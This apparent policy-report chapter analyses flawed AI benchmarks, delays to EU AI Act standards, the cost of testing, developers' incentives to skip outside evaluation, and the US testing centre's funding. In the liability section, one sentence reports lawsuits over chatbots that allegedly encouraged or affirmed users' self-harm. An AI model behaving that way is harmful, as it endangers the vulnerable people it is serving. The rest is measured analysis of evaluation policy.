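### Wrong questions and wrong answers

OpenAI's second reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was that many of its problems were faulty. The company picked out the 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

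Most often the hidden tests were too strict. One of them requires a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct repair fails if the function has any other name. Other tests check for work that nobody asked the model to do. In one case the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only the third.

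The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model had trouble with, so it probably overstates the error rate for the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. If a model can't solve any of them without inside knowledge, its highest legitimate score is 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, only 2.7 points below that limit.

Suppose a standard had required extra safeguards for any model scoring 85% or more. A weaker model that had memorised some repairs could have reached that threshold when a superb programming model with no knowledge of the answers could not. Nobody choosing 85% in 2024 would have had reason to expect this. OpenAI had tried hard to avoid such errors by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems before it settled on the 500.

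OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit in which AI agents under human supervision judged 200 tasks broken and engineers, in a separate review, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

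The best model's score of 80.3% amounts to 587 solved tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, depending on which of the audit's reviews one follows. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some of the broken tasks are so lenient that an incomplete repair passes. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

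Errors can therefore raise or lower a score. A dangerous-capability test can make a dangerous model look safe if it is too strict, or raise a false alarm if it is too lenient.

The errors in FrontierMath went unnoticed for longer, although mathematicians had vetted the problems. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the marketing firm Digital Applied, early human reviews had flagged about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. A month later, after a thorough human review, the figure was 42%. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

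Tests finished early can be expected to contain such errors because, while the best model solves 5% of the problems, evaluators have few good solutions to compare with the answer key. As models improve, some answers marked wrong turn out to be right. Epoch found faults in two problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro and gave the model credit for both, which is worth about four percentage points on Tier 4. OpenAI also says that flaws have become easier to find because models can now inspect the tests and the failed attempts in depth. People who finalise a test before any model can pass it therefore lack the best tools for checking it.

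Older standards have had the same trouble. In *Quantifying OSI*, a discussion on an internet-history mailing list, one participant recalls tracking down a timing fault in SMTP, the standard for sending email, in 1988, after people had used it for five years and probably sent well over a billion messages.

The usual remedy is to number the versions and keep correcting them. Epoch does this with FrontierMath and has kept the first version available so people can see what changed. But a correction can change whether a model crosses a threshold. Digital Applied gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 88% on the corrected Tier 4, about ten points higher than on the original. The model would have crossed an 80% threshold only on the corrected version.

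Any advance agreement on changes to the protocol should therefore cover corrections to the questions too. For a comparison between products, it seems reasonable to let the old result stand with a note. For a safety threshold, the corrected score should probably count even after release, since the model is as dangerous as it was before the correction. A developer or regulator who dislikes a result might look for errors that would change it. An independent group that reviews all the questions, including the ones the model got right, would make this harder.

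### What secrecy costs

OpenAI could audit the public part of SWE-bench Pro because anyone can read those tasks. With a held-out test, outsiders have to trust the people who hold the questions. Hiding the questions protects them from contamination but also reduces the number of people who might notice a mistake.

A reader can't tell how many errors DualChem's answer key contains. If a third of the answers were wrong, the best models' 67% would be close to a perfect score, and the benchmark would have been nearly saturated when it was published. Nothing suggests that DualChem has that many errors, but FrontierMath shows that expert review doesn't rule them out.

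Part of this problem is avoidable. Epoch has made 12 FrontierMath problems public, which at least shows what kind of question the benchmark contains. The owner of a held-out test could also let independent reviewers see the whole test under a confidentiality agreement, and could publish the old questions when new ones replace them. Publishing old questions works badly for chemistry if the questions would help someone do harm.

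There is much less reason to hide the rules for running and judging a test, because models can't learn the answers from a list of permitted tools or a threshold. Governments sometimes withhold such information anyway. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US government declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

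### Two elephants and no gap

A test can measure the wrong thing even if its questions are flawless and no model has ever seen them. FrontierMath accepts only answers that a computer can easily grade, such as a whole number or a matrix. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that competitions with such answers usually require rather different skills from competitions that ask for proofs. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems fit this argument, although the Erdős problems are also much harder.

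Epoch could move from testing answers to testing proofs by publishing another benchmark. A committee that had written an answer-based test into a formal standard would have to revise the standard, and by then companies might have contracts that refer to it and years of scores they want to keep comparing. This is lock-in, where people keep using a measure they know is inferior because changing it would be too disruptive. In coding, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro and later withdrew the recommendation, each time with a post on its website. A standard based on that advice would have needed two revisions.

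People who wrote standards for computer networks faced a similar timing problem. A passage from Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Computer Networks*, reposted on a blog as *A Critique of the OSI Model and Protocols* (2014), credits David Clark of MIT, a leading architect of the Internet, with a theory about it. When people discover a new subject, there is a burst of research. After that dies down, companies discover the subject and a wave of investment follows. The standard has to be written between the two. If people write it before the research is done, they don't understand the subject well enough and the standard is bad. If they write it after the investment, companies have already committed to other methods and ignore it. The theory compares the research and the investment to two elephants, which crush the people writing the standard if the gap between them is very short.

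The textbook's example is OSI, a set of network protocols that many experts in 1989 expected to dominate worldwide. By the time OSI appeared, universities were already widely using its rival, TCP/IP, on which the Internet runs. Equipment makers had begun to sell TCP/IP products and did not want to support a second system until they had to. Each company waited for another to offer OSI first, so none did.

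Clark disowns the theory, or at least its name. On his MIT web page, *David Clark*, he lists "The Apocalypse of Two Elephants" among the oddities and adds, "I never said that". In his slides for a talk to Internet engineers, *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (1992), he did call OSI the standards elephant of yesterday and ask when the standard for a newer technology would arrive, noting a possible mismatch. He listed both a quick process, to keep up with reality, and a slow one, to leave time to think. The slide ends with a belief in "rough consensus and running code", which means, more or less, that engineers should standardise what they have already seen working.

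The theory is useful for asking whether frontier AI has a gap between research and investment. For test questions, such a gap is hard to find. Companies were already using SWE-bench Verified to present new models before researchers had discovered how many of its problems were broken. One of the largest developers paid for FrontierMath. Research and commercial use are happening at the same time, often in the same companies, and neither shows any sign of pausing while a committee sets standards.

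But the comparison with networks is limited. Two computers need the same protocol to exchange data, so companies have to replace working equipment to adopt a late network standard. Evaluators can run a new chemistry test on any model they can still access, without replacing anything. Delay is therefore less harmful for test questions than it was for OSI, except when release decisions are made before the results are available.

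Rules about access and record-keeping are closer to the network case because companies build systems and habits around them, so leaving something out at the start can have lasting effects. In MIT CSAIL's *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI*, Clark says that the Internet never fully solved identity, and that people now have to work out how to identify AI agents as well.

NIST has tried to avoid this problem by standardising a method for making tests. Its August 2026 draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out four stages that organisations can follow to develop evaluations for their own purposes. The method should go out of date slowly, because it contains no fixed questions for models to memorise or outgrow. But two developers could both follow it correctly and get results that nobody can compare, and a developer that wanted an easy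 test would have a good deal of freedom to build one.

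## Why do formal standards take longer than a model generation?

A method for making tests, such as NIST's, can stay useful for years, so it suits formal standards, which can take years to write. ISO and IEC develop international AI standards through a joint committee. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, develop them through a joint AI committee called JTC 21. Drafts go through much the same stages in both systems.

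| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start the project | 12 weeks |
| Drafting | Experts write the text and the committee comments on it | Many months, often more than a year |
| Enquiry | After translation, national bodies vote and comment on the full draft | About 2 months, then 12 weeks |
| Resolving comments | The experts answer the comments and revise the text | Weeks to months |
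| Final vote | National bodies accept or reject the finished text | 8 weeks |
| EU assessment and citation | The European Commission checks the standard against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal | 3 months for the first AI standard |

The last row applies only to harmonised standards, which the Commission requests in support of a particular law. ISO normally aims to finish a project in 18, 24 or 36 months. The three votes alone take 32 weeks, even if nobody objects to the text.

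One international standard in development covers logging, the records that an AI system keeps of its own operation. ISO registered the full draft on 17 September 2025, and voting was to open on 18 November, after translation, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The vote closed on 10 February 2026, 146 days after registration. In July 2026 the standard was still listed as unfinished in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

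Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5, and the vote on logging was open during both releases. According to Epoch AI, models spend a median of about seven weeks at the top of its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. That is shorter than the gap between the two Claude releases, probably because any developer can take the lead.

ISO and IEC have also started work on a standard more closely related to frontier models. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that by February 2026 they had approved a project to define testing methods and performance criteria for large language models. If the project takes 36 months, the standard will appear in early 2029, which is 15 models later at 73 days per model. Its drafters can't test the text in 2026 on the models it will apply to in 2029, although some of the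 new models will be small improvements and a new model doesn't automatically make a standard wrong.

### The EU asks for standards before it has a law

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, which the EU did not publish until July 2024. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a JTC 21 secretariat presentation circulated by the Council of the EU, gives the first deadline as April 2025, while press reports give August 2025. CEN-CENELEC missed both dates. It told Euronews (2025) in April 2025 that the work would extend into 2026.

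A company doesn't have to use harmonised standards to comply with the Act. If it uses them, the European Commission explains, authorities presume that it meets the requirements those standards cover, and the burden is on the authorities to prove otherwise. Without a standard, the company has to show for itself that it complies, and it doesn't know what will satisfy the authorities.

The secretariat attributes the delay to the complexity and novelty of the standards, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who joined without ever having drafted a standard. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that the committees often struggled to agree even on which projects to start and what each should cover.

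The Commission asked for a new standard on quality management, even though adopting an existing one, such as the 2023 ISO and IEC standard on AI management systems, would have saved time. It did so because existing international work mostly protects the aims of the organisation using AI, whereas the AI Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of the people the system affects. A company could manage the risks to its own business very well and still have a recruitment tool that treats applicants unfairly.

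Delays of this kind are older than AI. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, describes JTC 21 as the largest committee structure anyone in the field has seen (Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*), but also points out that the revision of a European cement standard has been under way for over a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for some of their cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessments. The speed of AI development can't explain either delay, but it makes such delays more serious because the technology changes more while the committee works.

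In 2025 the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month the first duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin. The secretariat expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so companies might have received them after the compliance date.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties and tying their start to the availability of standards, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital rules. The Council and the Parliament settled on fixed dates instead. Duties for uses such as hiring and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

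Late standards were a main reason for the postponement, but not the only one. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* notes that several member states had also been slow to designate the authorities and assessors the law requires. The postponement might have happened even if the standards had been ready on time.

If the duties began only when the standards were ready, anyone who wanted to postpone the duties would have a reason to prolong the drafting. A fixed date avoids this and lets companies plan, but they may again have to comply without a standard if the committee is late.

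### A smaller group and one vote fewer

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work and have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out the two main measures. A small drafting group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the final vote.

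Leaders of several of the standards projects asked to restore the normal process, arguing that handing the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). The chair of JTC 21 responded with a plan to carry out the decisions while taking experts' concerns into account.

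In an ordinary working group, members can argue about a clause while it is still easy to change. The critics stood to lose that chance under the October measures, because the shortened steps have the small group write the text and the others comment on a nearly finished draft. They can still object, but they have to persuade people who have already agreed among themselves. CEN-CENELEC replied that every draft would still go to the working groups for comments and then to a public enquiry, so nobody would be shut out altogether.

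The final vote lets national bodies check how the editors handled their comments. Without it, comments from a successful enquiry wait for the next version, which JTC 21 would start preparing immediately after publication. A company could then build its procedures around a text that the committee was already revising. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, told clients to expect late changes and concentrate on measures that would be useful anyway, such as data governance and bias testing.

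People who joined recently or can spare only a few hours a month are the most likely to lose influence. *Generative AI and international standardization* observes that full-time standards experts know the unintuitive procedures best and find it easier to advance their employers' agendas. Drawing a group from already active experts probably strengthens that advantage. But a slow process also favours full-time experts, because a small charity may be able to send someone to meetings for six months but not for three years. Speed therefore doesn't always hurt outsiders, provided they can read the draft in time and someone has to answer their comments.

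The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, notes that CEN and CENELEC also have to make discretionary choices about how to protect people's safety and rights when writing the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had complained that the public could not see who sat on JTC 21, whom they represented or what the minutes recorded. The European Commission replied that drafting was a private activity, but accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail and check the results.

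The inquiry continued until at least late 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request to the Commission that November. Publishing members' affiliations would take little time compared with another vote, so more openness need not slow the process.

### The draft that everyone in the room supported

The draft quality management standard, EN 18286, failed its enquiry vote. The working group had agreed on it unanimously on 14 October 2025, and national bodies then had until late January to vote. Too few members voted in favour, and those who did represented too small a share of the population. The draft also drew 1,288 comments. Because the vote failed, the committee could not use the new shortcut to publication.

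The project editor prepared answers to all the comments, and the committee set aside five days in London in March for requests to reconsider them. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The citation came exactly a year after the working group's unanimous agreement, which is five times the gap between the two Claude models.

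The failed vote is good evidence that an enquiry does more than confirm the experts' decision. A unanimous working group had missed, or at least not settled, objections strong enough to defeat the draft. It is less clear that the final standard is safer as a result, since national bodies can vote against a draft for being too strict as well as too weak.

The failure probably delayed the standard by a few months. Adoption came less than half a year after the enquiry ended, and some of that time would have gone on preparing the standard for publication anyway. The citation came almost 14 months before the first high-risk duties under the Omnibus, whereas under the original law it would have come ten weeks after they began. There was time for the extra round of agreement because the legislators had already moved the deadline.

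The Commission's own check took three months, although seven of its officials had followed the drafting as non-voting observers on the committee. The Commission said that taking part early helped it spot problems that would otherwise have led to rejection at the end, as had often happened when it relied on outside consultants. About a dozen officials had also reviewed all the existing drafts in February 2025. The final assessment might well have taken longer without this work.

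### Where the other standards stand

The Commission asked for AI Act standards in ten areas, including risk management, datasets, human oversight and cybersecurity. As of December 2026, EN 18286 is the only one it is known to have cited. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin dated 2 December, describes it as the first.

The risk management standard is among the more advanced of the remaining standards. The project began on 9 April 2024, according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. The draft reached the enquiry stage on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. Publication would then come almost three years after the project began and a quarter later than the target of late 2026. The cybersecurity draft also entered enquiry on 7 May 2026, and the logging draft followed three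 weeks later.

The drafts on bias and datasets are further behind. In February 2026 the committee was still adjusting both and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June for a check before the enquiry. In July the Luxembourg data sheet still listed both as under development, along with drafts on transparency, human oversight and conformity assessment.

If CEN and CENELEC publish the risk standard on 30 March 2027 and the Commission again takes three months to cite it, companies would have five months from the start of July to adapt their procedures before the first high-risk duties apply. A delay like the one that followed the failed vote on EN 18286 would use up all of that time.

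### High-risk systems and frontier models

These standards are meant for high-risk AI systems rather than frontier models as such. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use, so a simple program that ranks job applicants can qualify, while an extremely capable model may not if nobody has built it into such a product. The JRC brief says that the Commission's request leaves out the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. The standards should still work for a high-risk system that contains such a model, so a company selling a recruitment tool built on a frontier model would use them, while the model's developer has separate duties.

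The Omnibus did not postpone those separate duties. The Commission's AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, and developers already had the Code of Practice to follow. The EU therefore had rules ready for frontier models even though the JTC 21 standards were late.

The case is better evidence about the procedure. A European standard for testing frontier models would have to go through the same votes, and work on one could hardly have started in autumn 2025. On 30 September that year, the technical board stopped registering new projects outside the Commission's request until the committee had dealt with the enquiries on the requested standards, which were late. The board did this even though it accepted that some of the proposed projects met real market needs.

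Drafting might go faster for frontier models, since far fewer companies build them than sell high-risk systems and there might be fewer interests to reconcile. But it might also go slower. Smith attributes part of the delay to requests for standards where no established practice exists, and established practice is at least as lacking for tests for deception or help with biological weapons.

How much the delay matters also depends on what a standard contains. EN 18286 covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A developer can keep proper records for a model that did not exist when the committee chose the wording, so the three and a half years between request and citation do limited harm to the content. A list of test questions would probably not have lasted that long, as FrontierMath showed.

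The risk management draft goes a little further towards a threshold. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but specifies no acceptable levels. A company could comply by choosing a lenient level and documenting it, unless an assessor found the choice unreasonable. After almost three years of work, someone else would still have to decide the limit. That may be sensible, since no single number would fit everything the document covers, from exam marking to border control. A committee might agree on a number for a narrower danger, such as help with chemical weapons, but it would first have to agree on the test.

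### Quicker ways to get a text

NIST has tried to shorten the drafting stage. In 2025 it began to write "zero drafts", early texts that it prepares with public comments and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point. Outsiders can comment without joining a national committee. But a zero draft doesn't remove the votes, so the procedure still takes at least 32 weeks unless the standards body also skips one. Members who took no part in the early draft may also reopen its main choices. Because NIST left specific methods out of its outline for testing, the draft saves time only on the general parts of a standard, which were less likely to become outdated.

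The Commission can also publish guidance itself. On 19 May 2026 it opened a consultation on how to tell whether a system is high-risk, with five weeks for public responses, less than half the length of an enquiry vote. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes worked examples, such as a program that makes a household gas appliance more efficient. The program counts as high-risk if a failure could cause an explosion, whatever the maker says it is for. Such guidance helps a company find out whether it has duties but doesn't explain how to test the program, and following it brings no presumption of compliance.

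Stopgaps can also be late. JTC 21 decided to soften the effect of delays by writing a technical report on what companies could expect from the coming standards. The report was still under development in July 2026, when EN 18286 had already been published.

The AI Act itself provides a stronger substitute. Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are requirements it writes in place of a harmonised standard. It may do so if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline and no citation is likely within a reasonable time. A company that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of compliance. The article also covers the duties for general-purpose models, so the Commission could in principle use it for frontier models without waiting for a committee like JTC 21.

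Common specifications skip the enquiry and final vote by national standards bodies, though member states still have a say through their own committee. Using them would be faster, but would make the Commission responsible for technical choices that it now leaves to CEN and CENELEC. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the February 2025 review had confirmed its in-house expertise, but that review involved commenting on drafts that others had written. For a test of frontier models, its staff would have to write the requirements themselves, in areas where even specialists are still working out what to measure.

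## Who pays, and why does voluntary participation leave gaps?

If the Commission's staff wrote a test for frontier models, taxpayers would pay for their time. When a standards committee writes the test, the experts' employers usually pay for their time. Someone also has to pay to run the test on each new model, and a developer that waits for the results may lose sales.

### From $300 a problem to a month's sales

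The cost of a formal standard is hard to see because nobody bills for the committee's time. If ten experts spent 15 minutes on each of the 1,288 comments on the EU's draft quality management standard, they used 3,220 hours, or nearly two years of one person's full-time work. At $100 an hour, that is $322,000 for one round of comments on one document. I invented the hours and the hourly rate to illustrate the scale.

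On the forum LessWrong, the commenter flying buttress made a rough estimate that writing FrontierMath's test questions cost $400,000 to $2 million, based on Epoch AI's job advertisements. These offered a project lead $200,000 a year for about seven months, and mathematicians $300 to $1,000 per problem. The estimate assumes about 1,000 problems, but the benchmark had only 350 when Epoch corrected it, so payments to mathematicians may have totalled only $105,000 to $350,000. The later corrections will have added to the cost.

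The cost of running a benchmark recurs with every model. Epoch's Erdős benchmark has 68 problems with a budget of up to $300 each, so a full run costs at most $20,400. The first five models used up the budget on nearly every attempt, so the first round must have cost about $100,000.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes extra attempts by GPT-6 Astra with larger budgets. These raised the number of problems it had solved from two to five, and the total bill to over $220,000. Each of the three additional solutions cost at least $363, so a tester who stuck to the $300 limit would have missed them all. Epoch also varied the software in these attempts, so the larger budgets may not fully explain the improvement. Missing such results matters more in a hacking test than in mathematics, because a tester with a small budget could underestimate what a model would do for a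 criminal group with a large one.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of running the best available model on three benchmarks of science, mathematics and programming rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Over roughly the same period, April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching any given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Both can be true because better models do much more computing per question. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much of it, the total cost rises tenfold.

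An evaluator who spends $20,000 testing this year's best model might need $60,000 to $360,000 for next year's if the trend continues and spending is not capped. But checking whether cheaper models have reached last year's danger level should cost less each year. Gundlach and colleagues warn that small academic groups are struggling with the cost, and that better-funded private firms have taken over some of the work without publishing all their data.

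Staff may cost more than computing. Five specialists paid a hypothetical $5,000 a week each would cost $100,000 over a four-week test, five times the price of one Erdős run.

Delay can cost much more than the specialists or the computing. If a new model would bring in $30 million of extra revenue a week, waiting four weeks costs up to $120 million, a thousand times the $120,000 for specialists and computing. The true loss is probably smaller, since many customers will buy a month later, but some may go to a rival. For a small developer with $30,000 a week at stake, the wait and the test cost the same. White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

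### Two companies that both want testing

Suppose a good chemistry test costs $1 million to write and saves each of ten developers the $300,000 it would have spent on a worse one. Together they would save $3 million, but a developer that paid the whole $1 million itself would lose $700,000. Each does best if another developer pays and it uses the test for free.

One way to address this is to let the company that pays for a test own it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of FrontierMath's problems, and Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share those questions and answers with anyone else. Ownership gives a company a reason to pay, but it also gives rivals less reason to trust the test, which makes the test less useful as a common standard.

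A similar problem comes up when developers decide whether to run tests. Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a model. Thorough outside testing costs a company $40 million, $36 million of it from waiting. Each test makes a serious accident less likely, and an accident would bring angry customers and hasty laws for both companies. So each test is worth $30 million to each company, whoever runs it. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

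| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A +20, B +20 | A −10, B +30 |
| A skips | A +30, B −10 | A 0, B 0 |

Both companies do better if both test (top left) than if neither does (bottom right). But if B tests, A gets $30 million by skipping and $20 million by testing. If B skips, A gets nothing by skipping and loses $10 million by testing. A is therefore $10 million better off skipping, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither tests.

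In general, if a test costs a company *c* and is worth *b* to every company, a company gains *c* − *b* by skipping it. Yet all *n* companies are better off if they all test than if none do, as long as *nb* is greater than *c*. Having more companies can make the problem worse. With nine companies, a $40 million test worth $5 million to each would pay off if all nine ran it (9 × 5 = 45), but each would gain $35 million by skipping it.

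Developers' policies and conduct show some signs of this structure. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the non-profit and seven outside experts grade nine developers. One reviewer notes that OpenAI's safety policy leaves room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. The index also finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this retreat began before governments had a durable alternative.

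### What would make testing pay?

The example leaves out any reward a company gets for running its own test. If customers, courts or public opinion make testing worth at least $10 million more to the company that does it, skipping the test is no longer more profitable.

Suppose a hospital group will buy only from a developer with an outside test report, and the contract is worth $15 million in profit before the $10 million cost of testing. If B skips testing, A now gains $5 million by testing, so it tests. But if B tests too and they split the contract, B ends up with $27.5 million, less than the $30 million it gets by skipping, so only A tests. For both to test, the contract would have to be worth more than $20 million. Customer demand can therefore lead some companies to test but not all, even when the companies are identical.

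Liability works differently because one company's lawsuits don't reduce another's. If skipping the test raises a company's chance of paying $2 billion in damages by one percentage point, skipping it costs $20 million on average, enough to make both companies test. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death suits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. Those cases have a known victim and usually a record of the conversation. It would be much harder to show which of several models helped an unknown hacker. And no company can pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak a deterrent for the worst accidents.

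A test can also increase a company's liability. If the test reveals a fault and the company releases the model anyway, the test report may become evidence in court. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against testing, unless the courts treat failure to test as negligent in itself.

Reputation depends on people noticing who tested and how well. The best overall grade in the index was a C+, for Anthropic, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. It's hard to know whether any of these companies lost customers over their grades. Most buyers can't tell a demanding test from an easy one, so a company may get much of the same credit for a short, cheap test as for a demanding one.

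### Who lets outsiders in

The record is more mixed than the simple example predicts. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five of the developers, and looks at one leading model from each.

| Developer and model | Outside testers named for the period before release | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | Not specified |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISSI, AISI | Offered to all; some decline |
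| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Paid for their time |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight, including Scale AI, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | Not specified |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None specified | – |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None, by its own account | – |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No public mention | – |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | – |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | – |

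Four of the nine named an outside tester. Some of the others may have done more than they published, since the table doesn't show xAI's work with SecureBio, for instance. Participation also varies by model. CAISI and Apollo Research both had access to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, but the index lists only AISI for its successor.

The index found no mention of any of the nine companies hiring an independent expert to check their own dangerous-capability evaluations. Outside testers don't fill this gap, because they may never see whether the developer's staff used weak prompts or misread their own results.

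Participation is even lower for agents, which are products that use a model to carry out tasks such as browsing or office work. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 agents, of which 25 disclose no internal safety results, 23 give no data from outside testing, and only four have their own system card. Tests of the underlying model may cover some of the risk, but not what happens once a company connects the model to a customer's email.

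Developers that do take part still control much of what the public learns. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators need its approval to publish pre-release results, and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind has the final say over its model cards. OpenAI's reason is that it has to protect confidential information. That is a fair reason to withhold details of its safeguards, but a weaker one for withholding a score.

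The harm these gaps cause depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon can choose an untested model, so careful testing at four companies offers limited protection if a fifth has an equally capable model that it hasn't tested. The gap in testing matters less as long as the untested models are clearly weaker, but it is hard to know how much weaker they are without testing them.

### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

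A government can pay for tests that no single company would fund, and publish the results for everyone. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, that job falls mainly to CAISI, which receives $10 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of the budget of AISI, its UK counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from a few months earlier, says AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff.

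If each employee cost $200,000 (an invented figure), $10 million would pay for 50 people and no computing. If the centre instead spent $1 million on computing, and that bill tripled each year (the low end of the range Gundlach and colleagues found), the bill would reach $9 million in two years. The centre could limit spending on each test, as Epoch does, but it might then underestimate what a model can do.

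The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over as acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. In November the centre still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by then the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead officials to alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

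In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented an executive order. The centre kept testing, but by November it had not resumed its reports on how particular models perform. NIST still publishes guidance on methods, including a November draft on uplift studies. There are good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as working instructions for an attack, but a complete halt also hides scores that customers and smaller developers could have used without paying for their own tests.

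It is hard to say how much the US centre still contributes in private. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the centre found. The centre may have found little, or it may have kept its findings confidential. No company is legally required to listen to the centre. OpenAI has nevertheless asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may want taxpayers to share the cost of testing, its rivals to be tested, or both.

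### When the tested company pays

Most alternatives to public money involve the developers in some way, and an evaluator who depends on a company's fees may go easy on it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares this risk to the case of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

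OpenAI replies that it never makes payment depend on the results. Google DeepMind says the same and checks evaluators' independence before it hires them. The Illinois measure SB 315 similarly lets developers pay for their yearly audits from 2028, but the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the outcome. These rules address the crudest form of the conflict of interest, but they do less to stop a company that dislikes a report from hiring someone else next time without giving a reason.

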